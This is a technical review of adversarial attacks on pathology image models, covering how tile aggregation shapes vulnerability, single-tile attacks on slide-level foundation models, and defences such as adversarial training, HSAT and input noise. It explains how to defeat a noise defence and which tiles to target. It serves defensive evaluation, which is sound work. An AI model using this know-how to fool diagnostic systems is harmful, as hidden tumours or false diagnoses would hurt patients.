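Attention pooling combines feature vectors instead of scores. In the usual form, which *GCE-MIL* (2026) sets out, a small network g gives each tile's feature vector h_i an attention score z_i. The softmax turns these scores into weights that sum to one, and a classifier receives the weighted sum of the vectors:

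$$z_i=g(h_i),\qquad \alpha_i=\frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j}e^{z_j}},\qquad h_{\mathrm{slide}}=\sum_{i=1}^{N}\alpha_i h_i.$$

Suppose a slide has 100 tiles that each score 0.80, a slide is positive if it scores at least 0.50, and an attack lowers a tile's score to 0.10. If the slide score is the mean of the tile scores, each attacked tile lowers it by 0.007. The slide score is 0.506 after 42 tiles are attacked and 0.499 after 43, which makes the slide negative. If the slide score is instead the maximum tile score, it stays at 0.80 until the attacker has lowered all 100 tiles.

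For simplicity, we treat attention pooling as a weighted average of the tile scores. If the attacked tile receives half the weight, the slide score is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.80 = 0.45, so attacking one tile is enough. The next table adds the opposite attack, in which all 100 tiles start at 0.10 and the attacker can raise a tile to 0.80.

| Aggregator | Tiles needed to hide a positive slide | Tiles needed to make a negative slide positive |
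|---|---|---|
| Average | 43 | 58 |
| Maximum | 100 | 1 |
| Attention | 1, if it gets over 43% of the weight | 1, if it gets over 57% of the weight |

When a slide's score is the maximum of its tile scores, an attacker can raise a false alarm by altering a single tile, but to hide a tumour they must find and suppress every tile that shows it. False alarms are also less dangerous, because a pathologist who looks at the slide can correct them.

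If the slide score is the average of N tile scores between 0 and 1, changing one tile can move it by at most 1/N, or 0.001 on a slide with 1,000 tiles. Averaging feature vectors instead gives no such limit unless the encoder bounds their length, as most ViTs do with a final normalisation layer.

With attention, having many tiles protects the slide's prediction much less. If all 100 tiles on a slide start with equal attention scores, each has 1% of the weight, and the attacker must raise one tile's score by 4.6 to give it half. On a slide with 10,000 tiles, a hundred times as many, the required rise only doubles, to 9.2. Whether a model allows such a rise depends on its training. In the original 2018 design, a tanh function limits the attention scores, and the learned weights determine those limits.

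For a small change to tile i, the slide vector moves by approximately

$$\Delta h_{\mathrm{slide}}\approx\alpha_i\big(\Delta h_i+(h_i-h_{\mathrm{slide}})\,\Delta z_i\big).$$

The first term comes from the tile's altered features and the second from its altered attention score. Both include the factor α_i, so altering a tile with a small α_i has little effect at first. *ASMIL* lists over-concentrated attention, in which a few tiles receive most of the weight, among the known problems of the method. An attacker with a copy of the aggregator can identify those tiles and alter them.

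An attack that works by increasing a tile's attention weight may also be easier to notice. *GCE-MIL* notes that systems often present the tiles with the largest weights as the explanation for a prediction. The altered tile would then appear at the top of the list, and a pathologist might wonder why ordinary tissue had determined the diagnosis.

### When every tile is attacked

Averaging did not protect the ResNet in the 2022 study, although hiding one of the example slides would take 43 altered tiles. Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues drew 100 tiles from each slide and attacked every tile in the test set, so no intact tiles were left to offset the altered ones. The attack also used the correct labels, which are the same for every tile on a slide, so all the errors on a slide were in the same direction.

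Averaging tile scores reduces errors only if they are rare or cancel out. If random noise independently shifts each tile score up or down by about 0.2, the average of 100 tiles shifts by only about 0.02, but an attack that lowers every score by 0.2 also lowers the average by 0.2.

A universal pattern is an intermediate case. Wang and colleagues report that their fixed pattern spread the predicted probabilities across all classes rather than pushing tiles towards one wrong class. Suppose there are nine classes, and the correct one gets a probability of 12% on average while the other eight get 11% each. Most single tiles could be misclassified, yet the average over a large slide would still favour the correct class. However, their plots show the attacked features collapsing into one tight cluster. If that gives most tiles the same wrong label, averaging won't help. They measured accuracy only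 on tiles, so it is unclear whether averaging would recover the correct label for a slide.

For the same reasons, the attack success rate (ASR) on tiles can differ widely from the drop in slide AUROC. The next table shows two invented cases, each with one diseased and one healthy slide of 100 tiles each. Both cases use a cut-off of 0.50 and average the tile scores to get the slide score. In case A, all the tiles on a slide have the same score. In case B, half the tiles on the diseased slide show tumour, and their scores fall from 0.90 to 0.60. The other half show normal tissue, and their scores fall from 0.20 to 0.05.

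| | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Diseased slide, average score | 0.60 → 0.45 | 0.55 → 0.325 |
| Healthy slide, average score | 0.30 → 0.40 | 0.20 → 0.45 |
| Tiles whose prediction changes | 100 of 200 | 0 of 200 |
| Slide AUROC | 1 → 1 | 1 → 0 |

In case A, the attack changes half the tile predictions but not the ranking of the slides. In case B, it changes no tile prediction but reverses the ranking, because many small shifts in the wrong direction add up.

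This helps explain an odd pair of results from 2022. At 0.38 of a grey level, PGD changed only about half of the ResNet's tile predictions but pushed its slide AUROC below chance. Even where a tile's prediction stayed the same, PGD probably moved its score in the wrong direction. A study that reports only tile ASR can miss this. *Hierarchical Self-Supervised Adversarial Training for Robust Vision Models in Histopathology* is one of the few studies that report tile and slide results separately.

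Under the maximum rule, too, an attacker who perturbs every tile doesn't have to find the positive ones, which are usually a small minority. In *Interpreting Vulnerabilities of Multi-Instance Learning to Adversarial Perturbations*, Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2022) add one perturbation to every instance in a bag (for a slide, every tile).

Their first method makes a separate perturbation for each bag. It computes how the bag's prediction depends on each instance, then gets a single direction by either averaging over all instances or using only the instance with the largest attention weight. It takes a step in that direction and repeats the process until the prediction changes. Using only one instance is based on the finding that the vast majority of weights were close to zero in an attention-pooling network trained on bags of handwritten digits. The second method adds up perturbations from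 many bags in turn, trimming the total to a size limit, until this single universal pattern fools enough of the bags.

Zhang and colleagues tested five neural networks and five older methods on image databases, classic benchmarks and video, and found that perturbations made using one network could fool others. The study shows that learned aggregation is open to attack, but it gives less evidence of how often an attack would succeed on a slide, where a bag may hold thousands of tiles.

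### One altered tile per slide

Altering every tile of a slide takes a lot of computation, and Liu, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect in Pathology*, asked how much damage a single tile can do. Their targets were three slide-level foundation models, CHIEF, PRISM and TITAN, each of which combines a tile encoder with a pretrained aggregator. (This PRISM is a model and has no connection with the benchmark of the same name.)

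They assumed that the attacker has the encoder and the aggregator but knows nothing about the final classifier, not even which diagnosis it makes. This is plausible, because laboratories can reuse one slide vector for several tasks. Without labels, the attacker can't aim for a wrong answer, so the attack tries to move the slide vector as far as possible from its original position:

$$\max_{|\delta|\le\varepsilon}\ \mathrm{MSE}\big(\hat z,\,z\big).$$

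Here z is the slide vector before the attack, ẑ is the vector after the attacker adds the perturbation δ to the chosen tile, and MSE is the mean squared difference between the two.

The team cut slides into tiles of 512 by 512 pixels, at most 7,000 per slide, and trained a small classifier for each of six tasks. They drew 300 slides per task, picked one tile at random from each, and altered it by at most four grey levels. They describe one tile as about 0.1% of a slide, which implies roughly 1,000 tiles per slide. They repeated each attack four times and averaged the results.

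The team ran the FGSM, BIM, MIM and C&W attacks. BIM takes 20 small steps, much as PGD does, and MIM adds momentum, which carries part of each step's direction into the next. C&W looks for a small perturbation with a large effect, so it may not use the whole budget. The table gives slide accuracy in percent for renal cancer subtyping and for tumour detection on Camelyon16, a collection of lymph-node slides.

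| Task and model | No attack | C&W | FGSM | MIM | BIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renal, CHIEF | 96.39 | 95.10 | 93.64 | 93.30 | 92.78 |
| Renal, TITAN | 94.50 | 81.62 | 79.12 | 80.24 | 83.68 |
| Renal, PRISM | 89.95 | 74.57 | 44.42 | 54.04 | 45.88 |
| Camelyon16, CHIEF | 84.31 | 76.59 | 51.34 | 60.32 | 55.79 |
| Camelyon16, TITAN | 98.32 | 73.57 | 41.78 | 42.28 | 43.62 |
| Camelyon16, PRISM | 95.30 | 84.14 | 45.39 | 59.31 | 47.82 |

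Many of the measured losses are far larger than the "up to 20%" given in the abstract. FGSM reduced TITAN from 98.32% to 41.78% on Camelyon16, a loss of 56.5 percentage points. The largest loss was PRISM's, from 89.90% to 28.25% on a twelve-class brain tumour task. CHIEF lost less than five percentage points on every task except Camelyon16. The other three tasks were predicting lung cancer subtype, oestrogen receptor status in breast cancer, and IDH mutation in brain tumours.

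Learned aggregation evidently gave some randomly chosen tiles far more influence than their share of the slide. If the model had averaged the scores of 1,000 tiles, one tile could have moved the average by at most 0.001, and few slides lie that close to the cut-off.

TITAN's result on Camelyon16 also suggests that the attack mostly made it call normal slides "tumour". The collection has 239 normal slides and 160 with tumour, so a model that called every slide "tumour" would be right about 40% of the time, close to TITAN's 41.78%. A separate experiment by Liu and colleagues supports this reading. They attacked 16 random tiles, one at a time, on each slide that a model had classified correctly, and succeeded more often on normal slides than on tumour slides. This difference fits the maximum rule, under which one suspicious tile is enough to make a slide positive.

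However, the models do not follow that rule strictly. Altering a normal tile on a tumour slide sometimes made the model classify the slide as normal. This could not happen if the slide score were the maximum tile score, because the tumour tiles would keep their high scores. It can happen with attention, because more weight on a normal tile leaves less for the tumour tiles.

Altering more tiles did much more damage than altering one tile more strongly. On the renal task, using MIM to alter eight tiles, optimised together, instead of one lowered CHIEF's accuracy from 94.2% to 71.5%, PRISM's from 56.7% to 33.7% and TITAN's from 79.7% to 26.8%. Raising the perturbation budget for a single tile from 4 to 64 grey levels lowered TITAN's accuracy only from 81.7% to 76.4% and left CHIEF's almost unchanged. Once an attack has thoroughly disrupted a tile's features, extra noise may add little, because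 the tile's weight still limits its effect on the slide's prediction.

### Doubts about the attack and its budget

FGSM did more damage than both BIM and MIM in 12 of the 18 combinations of model and task. This fails a standard check for weak attacks, because BIM and MIM take 20 steps to FGSM's one and should do more damage. The objective may be partly responsible, since the attacks maximise the shift in the slide vector and BIM may have shifted it further than FGSM in directions that the classifier ignores. FGSM also moves every pixel value by the full four grey levels, while repeated small steps can reverse and stop short of the limit. Measuring how far each attack moved the slide vector would show whether BIM and MIM shifted it less than FGSM did.

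The FGSM formula in the article also leaves out a step. Before the attack, ẑ equals z, so their squared difference is at its minimum of zero, where its gradient is also zero. FGSM would therefore leave the tile unchanged. The attack must have started from a slightly altered tile or relied on tiny rounding differences between two runs of the model.

A more serious problem is that the same MIM results are reported for two perturbation budgets. The table above gives them for four grey levels, but the appendix gives all six, with the same standard deviations, for sixteen. The appendix gives different figures for four grey levels, such as 50.9% instead of 42.3% for TITAN on Camelyon16. Either MIM ran at the larger budget in the main experiment or someone copied the wrong figures into one of the tables. It is not clear whether the other attacks have the same problem.

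The main finding still holds, because even an accuracy of 50.9% means that attacking one tile lowered TITAN's accuracy by 47 points. But these figures are not reliable enough to compare with tile-level results at exactly four grey levels. The attack success rates are even less reliable. On Camelyon16, FGSM's success rate against TITAN has a standard deviation of 25.6 points over the repeats, while the accuracy under attack has one of only 0.6. The two measures should vary together, because 98% of the slides were classified correctly before the attack.

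A control with random noise on one tile would also help. Liu and colleagues found that the models tolerate weak noise spread over all tiles, and they based a defence on this finding.

### The ranking of CHIEF, TITAN and PRISM

Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues compared a CNN and a ViT, combining tiles by averaging, but no published study appears to have compared attacks on the two kinds of encoder under the same learned aggregator. The closest evidence comes from Liu and colleagues, who conclude from their results that CHIEF is the most robust, followed by TITAN and then PRISM. The next table lists each model's components, with parameter counts from Liu and colleagues and aggregator descriptions from *CARE* (2026), which compares slide-level models.

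| Model | Tile encoder | Type of encoder | Encoder parameters | Aggregator | Aggregator parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHIEF | CTransPath | hybrid of convolutions and a Swin transformer | 28 million | attention pooling | 1.2 million |
| TITAN | CONCH v1.5 | ViT | 306 million | transformer | 159 million |
| PRISM | Virchow | ViT | 631 million | perceiver | 558 million |

None of the three has a purely convolutional encoder. CHIEF did best, though it should have done worst if convolutions made a system fragile. The ViT's advantage under averaging in 2022 may therefore not carry over to learned aggregators. This result doesn't show that convolutions help, because CHIEF also has the smallest encoder and aggregator and combines tiles differently.

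Differences between the aggregators alone could explain much of the ranking. In CHIEF, an altered tile affects the slide vector only through its own features and weight. In TITAN, the tile vectors exchange information by self-attention before the model combines them, so one altered tile can change all the other vectors. PRISM's perceiver uses a fixed set of learned vectors to gather information from all the tiles by attention, and an altered tile could have a large effect if several of these vectors attend strongly to it.

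Choosing the tile at random may also have made CHIEF look more robust than it is. If most of its attention weights are close to zero, as in the network that Zhang and colleagues measured, a random tile will usually contribute little to the prediction. An attacker who chose the tile with the largest weight might do much better. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they tried only random selection.

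The ranking of the other two models, PRISM and TITAN, varies with the attack and task. PRISM lost more accuracy than TITAN in 17 of the 24 combinations of attack and task, but TITAN lost more on Camelyon16 under all four attacks and on four of the six tasks under C&W. On the renal task with eight altered tiles, TITAN ended with lower accuracy than PRISM when the attack optimised the tiles together, but higher accuracy when it altered them one after another.

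Liu and colleagues attribute the robustness ranking to model size. They suggest that larger networks can have more complicated decision boundaries and steeper gradients, so small changes in the input grow more easily into large changes in the output. The rankings by size and robustness match, but with only three models, two unrelated rankings would match by chance one time in six. Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues also noticed that larger models tended to be more vulnerable, but named their ViT as an exception.

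Tile-level results for the encoders suggest that size is not the whole explanation. In *THUNDER*, PGD at ε = 0.0015 (0.38 of a grey level) lowered the classification score of Virchow, PRISM's encoder, by 41.0 points, ranking it sixth of 23 encoders for robustness. TITAN's encoder, half as large, ranked lower. On slides, however, TITAN mostly did better than PRISM. The tile and slide tests used different budgets and tasks, but a large influence from the aggregators could explain the reversal.

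Liu and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that their study does not separate the encoder from the aggregator. One way to separate them is to measure, for each attack, how far the altered tile's features move and how far the slide vector moves when the aggregator receives a feature shift of a standard size. A large movement in the tile's features would indicate a fragile encoder, and a large movement in the slide vector would indicate a sensitive aggregator.

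Other researchers already combine encoders and aggregators in this way on unattacked slides. *FALFormer* (2024) tested features from a ResNet-50 and from CTransPath with the same four aggregators. On Camelyon16, switching from the ResNet to CTransPath raised accuracy by between 2.3 points (from 86.05% to 88.37%) and 11.6 points (from 82.20% to 93.80%), depending on the aggregator. A comparison of these systems under attack would have to account for this difference in accuracy, for example by counting only the slides that both systems classified correctly before the attack.

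*Do Center Biases Propagate?* (2026) paired each of six foundation models with two aggregators to study robustness to misleading differences between medical centres rather than to attacks. With CONCH as the encoder, attention pooling scored 79.1 on Camelyon16, while TransMIL, a transformer aggregator, scored 66.2. On breast cancer slides from The Cancer Genome Atlas, TransMIL scored higher, at 90.5 compared with 88.8 for attention pooling. If resistance to attack varies in the same way, a ranking of CNN and ViT encoders under one aggregator may not hold under another.

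## Choosing and testing a defence

A developer whose CNN fails under attack can replace it with an undefended ViT, train the CNN on attacked tiles, or train a ViT on attacked tiles. Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues tried all three, so readers can check their advice to choose ViTs against their results.

### Training on attacked tiles

Ordinary training looks for parameters θ that make the loss L small on the training tiles. Adversarial training looks for parameters that make it small on the worst version of each tile within the budget:

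$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{|\delta_i|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big].$$

The inner maximum is an attack, usually PGD, and the outer minimum is ordinary training. Each training step perturbs a batch of tiles to raise the current network's loss, then updates the parameters to lower the loss on those perturbed tiles. The next step must compute new perturbations because the network has changed. A network trained on a fixed set of perturbed tiles may learn to ignore only those perturbations.

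Adversarial training with five PGD steps takes roughly six times as much computation as ordinary training, because each PGD step takes about as much as an ordinary training step. In the 2022 study, PGD took 2.5 seconds per tile on the ResNet and 4.4 on the ViT. At those speeds, perturbing 100 tiles from each of the 897 kidney training patients once would take about 2.6 days for the ResNet and 4.5 days for the ViT. Processing many tiles at once would shorten this, but training goes through the tiles repeatedly.

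Adversarial training tends to lower accuracy on unaltered tiles, because the network learns to avoid features that predict well but shift easily under attack. The lower accuracy affects all patients, even if nobody attacks the system.

### The three choices compared

Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues trained with PGD at ε = 0.0015 (0.38 of a grey level). The table gives AUROCs without an attack and under a PGD attack at the same ε.

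| Network | Kidney, no attack | Kidney, attacked | Stomach, no attack | Stomach, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, undefended | 0.960 | 0.429 | 0.782 | 0.000 |
| ViT, undefended | 0.958 | 0.827 | 0.768 | in supplement only |
| ResNet, adversarially trained | 0.954 | 0.932 | 0.754 | 0.595 |
| ViT, adversarially trained | 0.938 | 0.906 | 0.737 | 0.657 |

On the kidney task, the trained ResNet did clearly better than the undefended ViT under attack, and its AUROC was only 0.004 lower without an attack. It also did better at the two smaller attack budgets. Compared with the undefended ResNet, switching to an undefended ViT raised the AUROC under attack by 0.398, and training the ResNet raised it by 0.503.

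Training helped the ViT less, partly because the ViT had less to gain. Training lowered its AUROC by 0.020 when there was no attack, and from 0.944 to 0.932 under the weakest attack. At the highest attack budget, the trained ResNet led the trained ViT by 0.026, but this lead is uncertain. The ViT's AUROC had a standard deviation of 0.016 over five runs, and if the ResNet's varied as much, the lead would only just be statistically significant.

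On the stomach task, the trained ViT had a slightly lower AUROC than the trained ResNet without an attack, but a higher one under attack (0.657 versus 0.595). Neither model would be much use to a pathologist at those attacked scores.

The tile results also favour the trained ViT. PGD at the largest of the small perturbation budgets changed the prediction for 226 of the 450 kidney tiles on the undefended ResNet, 65 on the undefended ViT, 30 on the trained ResNet and 17 on the trained ViT. The article reports that the trained ViT outperformed the trained ResNet in 9 of 24 experiments, but 9 is the number in which it beat both the ResNet and BiT. The article's table shows a lower attack success rate on the trained ViT than on the trained ResNet in 17 of 23 experiments.

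The advice to choose a ViT is therefore reasonable for a developer who cannot retrain the network. If retraining is possible, adversarial training matters more than architecture on the kidney task, and which architecture is better afterwards depends on the task and the measure. Bai and colleagues' results on photographs are consistent with this, since a smoother activation function closed the gap between the architectures after adversarial training.

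### Dual batch normalisation

Adversarial training can conflict with batch normalisation, because the same stored mean and variance are used for both clean and attacked tiles. If a feature map averages 2.0 on clean tiles and 3.0 on attacked ones, and half the training tiles are attacked, the stored mean is 2.5, which is wrong for both. Dual batch normalisation uses separate normalisation layers for clean and attacked tiles but the same filters for both. A ViT with layer normalisation stores no such statistics, so it doesn't need separate layers.

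In use, however, the software has to select one set of layers with no indication of whether anyone has altered the tile. In the kidney task, dual batch normalisation protected well against PGD, but no better than ordinary adversarial training. Its AUROC without an attack was 0.946, compared with 0.954 for ordinary adversarial training, a small difference relative to a standard deviation of 0.028.

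### Attacks that the training did not include

After training on PGD, the ResNet also resisted FGSM, FAB, Square and AutoAttack at the same budget. These attacks all limit the change to each pixel value, as PGD does, and none changed more than 6.9% of the model's 450 predictions. Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues warn that both defences "require precise knowledge of the type of attack", which is too pessimistic for the ResNet when the attacks are closely related.

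The protection did not extend to AdvDrop, an attack that removes fine detail. The table gives AdvDrop's success rates before and after adversarial training, as a percentage of all 450 tiles.

| AdvDrop strength | ResNet | BiT | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 68.7 → 68.9 | 63.1 → 41.8 | 61.6 → 58.2 |
| 40 | 67.6 → 75.8 | 68.4 → 50.2 | 45.1 → 63.8 |
| 60 | 55.8 → 75.8 | 70.0 → 51.6 | 45.1 → 64.4 |

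At the two higher strengths, adversarial training made both the ResNet and the ViT easier to attack with AdvDrop, possibly because they learned to ignore fine patterns that PGD can alter and depended more on whatever AdvDrop removes. The undefended networks' results were erratic at these strengths, so the size of the increase in vulnerability is uncertain.

Testing a model only with the attack used to train it can be misleading. At 0.38 of a grey level, PGD, the training attack, changed 20.4% of the trained BiT's predictions, while FAB changed 39.3% and AutoAttack 41.6%. Testing with PGD alone would have missed about half of the vulnerable tiles.

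Protection also disappeared when perturbations were much larger. At 25.5 grey levels, PGD changed 72.4% of the trained ResNet's predictions and 64.0% of the undefended one's. The study tested nothing between 0.38 and 25.5 grey levels, so it is unclear whether these defences would stop a perturbation of one to four levels.

### Using the nesting of tiles, slides and patients

*Hierarchical Self-Supervised Adversarial Training for Robust Vision Models in Histopathology* trains models against much larger perturbations, of up to eight grey levels. Its method, HSAT, needs no diagnostic labels. It relies on the fact that tiles from the same slide, and slides from the same patient, usually share a diagnosis.

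For each patient in a batch, the software takes two slides, two tiles from each slide and two randomly altered versions of each tile, which makes eight images. Each image has partners at three levels: the other version of the same tile, images from the same slide, and images from the same patient. At each level l, the loss is

$$L_l=-\sum_i\frac{1}{|H_l(i)|}\sum_{h\in H_l(i)}\log\frac{e^{z_i\cdot z_h/\tau}}{\sum_{p\neq i}e^{z_i\cdot z_p/\tau}}.$$

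Here z_i is the feature vector of image i, H_l(i) is the set of its partners, and z_i · z_h is the cosine similarity of z_i and z_h. The constant τ sets how strongly differences in similarity affect the loss. The loss is low when an image resembles its partners more than it resembles the other images. For example, if τ = 0.1 and an image has a similarity of 0.9 to its only partner and 0.1 to one unrelated image, the loss is 0.0003. If an attack swaps the two similarities, the loss rises to 8.

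HSAT adds the losses for the three levels. Five steps of PGD perturb the images to increase this total loss, which pushes each image away from its partners. The training update then pulls them back together.

The team used OpenSRH, a collection of brain tumour images in seven classes from 303 patients. They trained on about 229,000 tiles from 243 patients and tested on 56,000 from the other 60. The images come from stimulated Raman histology, which uses lasers to image fresh tissue without dyes, so the results may not apply to H&E slides.

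The team classified each test tile by comparing its features with those of the nearest training tiles. The next table shows accuracy in percent without an attack and under a ten-step PGD attack at eight grey levels. All the networks started from ImageNet weights. "Ordinary" training uses the same three levels without attacks, and "tile-only" adversarial training uses only the two versions of each tile.

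| Backbone and training | Tiles, no attack | Tiles, attacked | Slides, no attack | Slides, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 80.1 | 13.1 | 85.6 | 10.5 |
| ResNet-50, tile-only adversarial | 50.8 | 50.3 | 60.3 | 60.7 |
| ResNet-50, HSAT | 66.5 | 57.0 | 77.4 | 71.2 |
| WideResNet-50, ordinary | 79.2 | 20.9 | 85.6 | 21.4 |
| WideResNet-50, HSAT | 68.4 | 53.1 | 80.9 | 71.2 |

HSAT made both backbones much more accurate under attack, but it lowered the ResNet-50's tile accuracy by 13.6 points when there was no attack. The HSAT-trained ResNet-50 would be more accurate overall only if attackers altered more than about 24% of all tiles in this way. A hospital might still accept the loss if a single successful attack could do great harm, but the network would make many more errors on unaltered tiles in order to prevent rare errors caused by attacks.

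HSAT's slide and patient levels mainly recovered accuracy that tile-only adversarial training had lost. They raised accuracy by 15.7 points on unattacked tiles but only 6.7 on attacked ones. Adding the slide level raised accuracy on attacked tiles from 50.3% to 55.1%, and adding the patient level raised it by another 1.9 points.

With tile-only training, slide accuracy was slightly higher under attack than without one, which suggests that the attack was too weak. An attacker who knew the correct labels could always leave a slide unchanged, so a well-aimed attack should never raise accuracy. The PGD test instead made each tile's features as different as possible from the originals, which can accidentally correct an error. A stronger test would push each tile towards training tiles of a wrong class.

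The tile results at four grey levels also need checking. The article gives the same six values for the HSAT ResNet-50 trained from ImageNet weights and the one trained from random weights, so someone probably copied one row into the other.

### Transfer to the hardened networks

The team also tested whether perturbations of eight grey levels made for one network reduced the accuracy of others. They used five networks, including a ResNet-101 with ordinary training. The table gives the loss of accuracy in percentage points, and its last two columns average over perturbations made for the other four networks.

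| Target | Tiles, own perturbations | Tiles, transferred | Slides, transferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 66.8 | 31.7 | 23.2 |
| ResNet-50, HSAT | 9.5 | 2.3 | 2.7 |
| WideResNet-50, ordinary | 58.5 | 32.2 | 28.1 |
| WideResNet-50, HSAT | 15.3 | 3.3 | 4.2 |
| ResNet-101, ordinary | 70.5 | 30.7 | 21.7 |

On average, HSAT nearly eliminated transfer in this test, but perturbations from another HSAT model were more damaging. The HSAT ResNet-50 lost 1.4 points of tile accuracy to perturbations from the ordinary ResNet-50 and 3.6 to those from the HSAT WideResNet-50. The HSAT WideResNet-50 likewise lost the most accuracy to perturbations from the HSAT ResNet-50. An attacker who knows that a hospital uses a hardened model would therefore do better to harden the surrogate as well.

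The experiment shows that adversarial training can protect a CNN against perturbations large enough to survive in an image file. All five networks are CNNs, so the experiment doesn't show whether a ViT would gain more or less from the same training.

### Adding random noise

Liu and colleagues tested a defence that needs no training. It adds random noise of up to ±1 grey level to every tile before encoding. The next table gives slide accuracy in percent for the three slide-level models they had attacked through a single tile.

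| Task and model | No attack | Attacked | Attacked, with noise defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon16, PRISM | 95.30 | 58.56 | 95.64 |
| Camelyon16, CHIEF | 84.31 | 56.21 | 86.58 |
| Camelyon16, TITAN | 98.32 | 42.79 | 98.49 |
| Renal, PRISM | 89.95 | 52.92 | 89.35 |
| Renal, CHIEF | 96.39 | 90.21 | 95.45 |
| Renal, TITAN | 94.50 | 79.30 | 94.33 |

Accuracy recovered almost completely, which is surprising for such weak noise. In the linear model of Goodfellow and colleagues, this noise would typically shift the score by about 0.01, while a perturbation of four grey levels shifts it by 24, so the noise would have almost no effect on the attack.

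The perturbations must therefore have depended on the exact pixel values, so a slight change to the tile ruined them. Encoding the attacked slides again without noise would also help confirm that the noise caused the recovery, rather than some other difference in processing.

Liu and colleagues describe no attack designed for the defended system. An attacker can draw random noise just as the hospital does and look for a perturbation that works for most draws. At each step, the attacker adds K different noise patterns η_k to the perturbed tile, computes the gradient for each, and follows the average:

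$$g=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\nabla_x L\big(f(x+\delta+\eta_k)\big).$$

Here f is the model, δ is the current perturbation, and L is whatever the attacker wants to increase, such as the shift in the slide vector. If the true average gradient for one pixel value is 0.2, and noise makes measurements vary around it with a standard deviation of 1, one measurement has the correct sign only 58% of the time. Averaging 100 measurements reduces the standard deviation to 0.1, so the average has the correct sign 98% of the time.

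This multiplies the computation in each step by K, but an attacker who alters one tile per slide would probably have enough computing power. The test should then apply fresh noise to the finished perturbation many times and report how often the attack succeeds.

The universal pattern of Wang and colleagues suggests that such an attack could work. It fooled encoders on thousands of new tiles, which differ from one another far more than two noisy copies of the same tile do. However, that pattern had a budget of 20 grey levels, so it is unclear whether a perturbation of four levels could be as stable.

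### Hardening foundation models

No published study appears to have adversarially trained one of the large pathology encoders now in use. Wang and colleagues suggest using their adversarial patterns for training. A developer would need to compute new patterns as the encoder changes during training, since it could easily learn to ignore a fixed one. Retraining only the classifier is unlikely to be enough, because Wang and colleagues' attack left the features of different tissue classes in one tight cluster.

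The closest result comes from training against ordinary variation in scanners and stains. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* fine-tuned ten encoders with one such method and ran the *THUNDER* benchmark, including its PGD attack, before and after fine-tuning. The table shows five of the ten.

| Encoder | Points lost under attack | Score of a linear classifier without attack |
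|---|---|---|
| Virchow2 | 31.1 → 7.7 | 84.8 → 85.1 |
| Midnight-12k | 35.7 → 23.2 | 84.4 → 84.6 |
| Prov-GigaPath | 40.6 → 28.6 | 82.4 → 83.0 |
| UNI2-h | 31.0 → 24.1 | 86.3 → 85.5 |
| Phikon-v2 | 41.9 → 38.8 | 79.3 → 80.7 |

Fine-tuning reduced the loss under attack for all ten encoders, and none lost more than 1.1 points without an attack. That is a much smaller drop than with HSAT, but the protection is also weaker. Nine of the ten encoders still lost at least 23 points under attack.

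The improvement in Virchow2 is nearly twice as large as any other. It may be real, but testing with a query-based attack such as Square would help rule out gradient masking.

Models that became more robust to differences between hospitals did not become correspondingly more robust to attack. Phikon-v2 had the largest gain in the robustness index, from 0.469 to 0.806, but one of the smallest gains in robustness under attack. Virchow2's index rose only from 0.858 to 0.918. A better score for stain or scanner robustness is therefore no substitute for an adversarial test.

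Other laboratories can't yet reproduce the recipe because the preprint *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* still had no method section in September 2026, and its team had released no training code. The team has released the fine-tuned versions of Midnight-12k and Phikon-v2, called Mascaret and Phaet, so anyone can attack those two models directly.

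### Checking a robustness claim before deployment

A hospital or developer can check a claim in the following order, starting with what the published results should already show.

1. **Compare defended alternatives, with their clean scores.** The undefended ViT looked like the best choice for kidney tiles only until the ResNet had adversarial training. HSAT's protection came with a loss of 13.6 points on unattacked tiles.
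2. **Repeat the test on the intended task, at slide level.** The trained ResNet had the higher attacked AUROC for kidney cancer and the trained ViT for stomach cancer.
3. **Test at one, four and eight grey levels, including budgets above the one used in training.** Training at 0.38 of a grey level gave the ResNet no protection at 25.5.
4. **Add attacks that the training did not use.** PGD found only half as many vulnerable tiles on the trained BiT as AutoAttack did, and AdvDrop became more effective against the trained ResNet.
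5. **Look for signs of a weak attack.** If accuracy rises under attack, as it did with tile-only adversarial training, use the correct labels to aim a stronger one. If one model improves far more than similar models, as Virchow2 did, add a query attack.
6. **Design an attack for the defence itself.** Liu and colleagues restored almost all the lost accuracy with noise, but only against perturbations that took no account of it. The new attack should average over the noise.
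7. **Measure transfer from a hardened surrogate.** Perturbations from an ordinary ResNet-50 cost the HSAT ResNet-50 less than half as much tile accuracy as those from another HSAT network.
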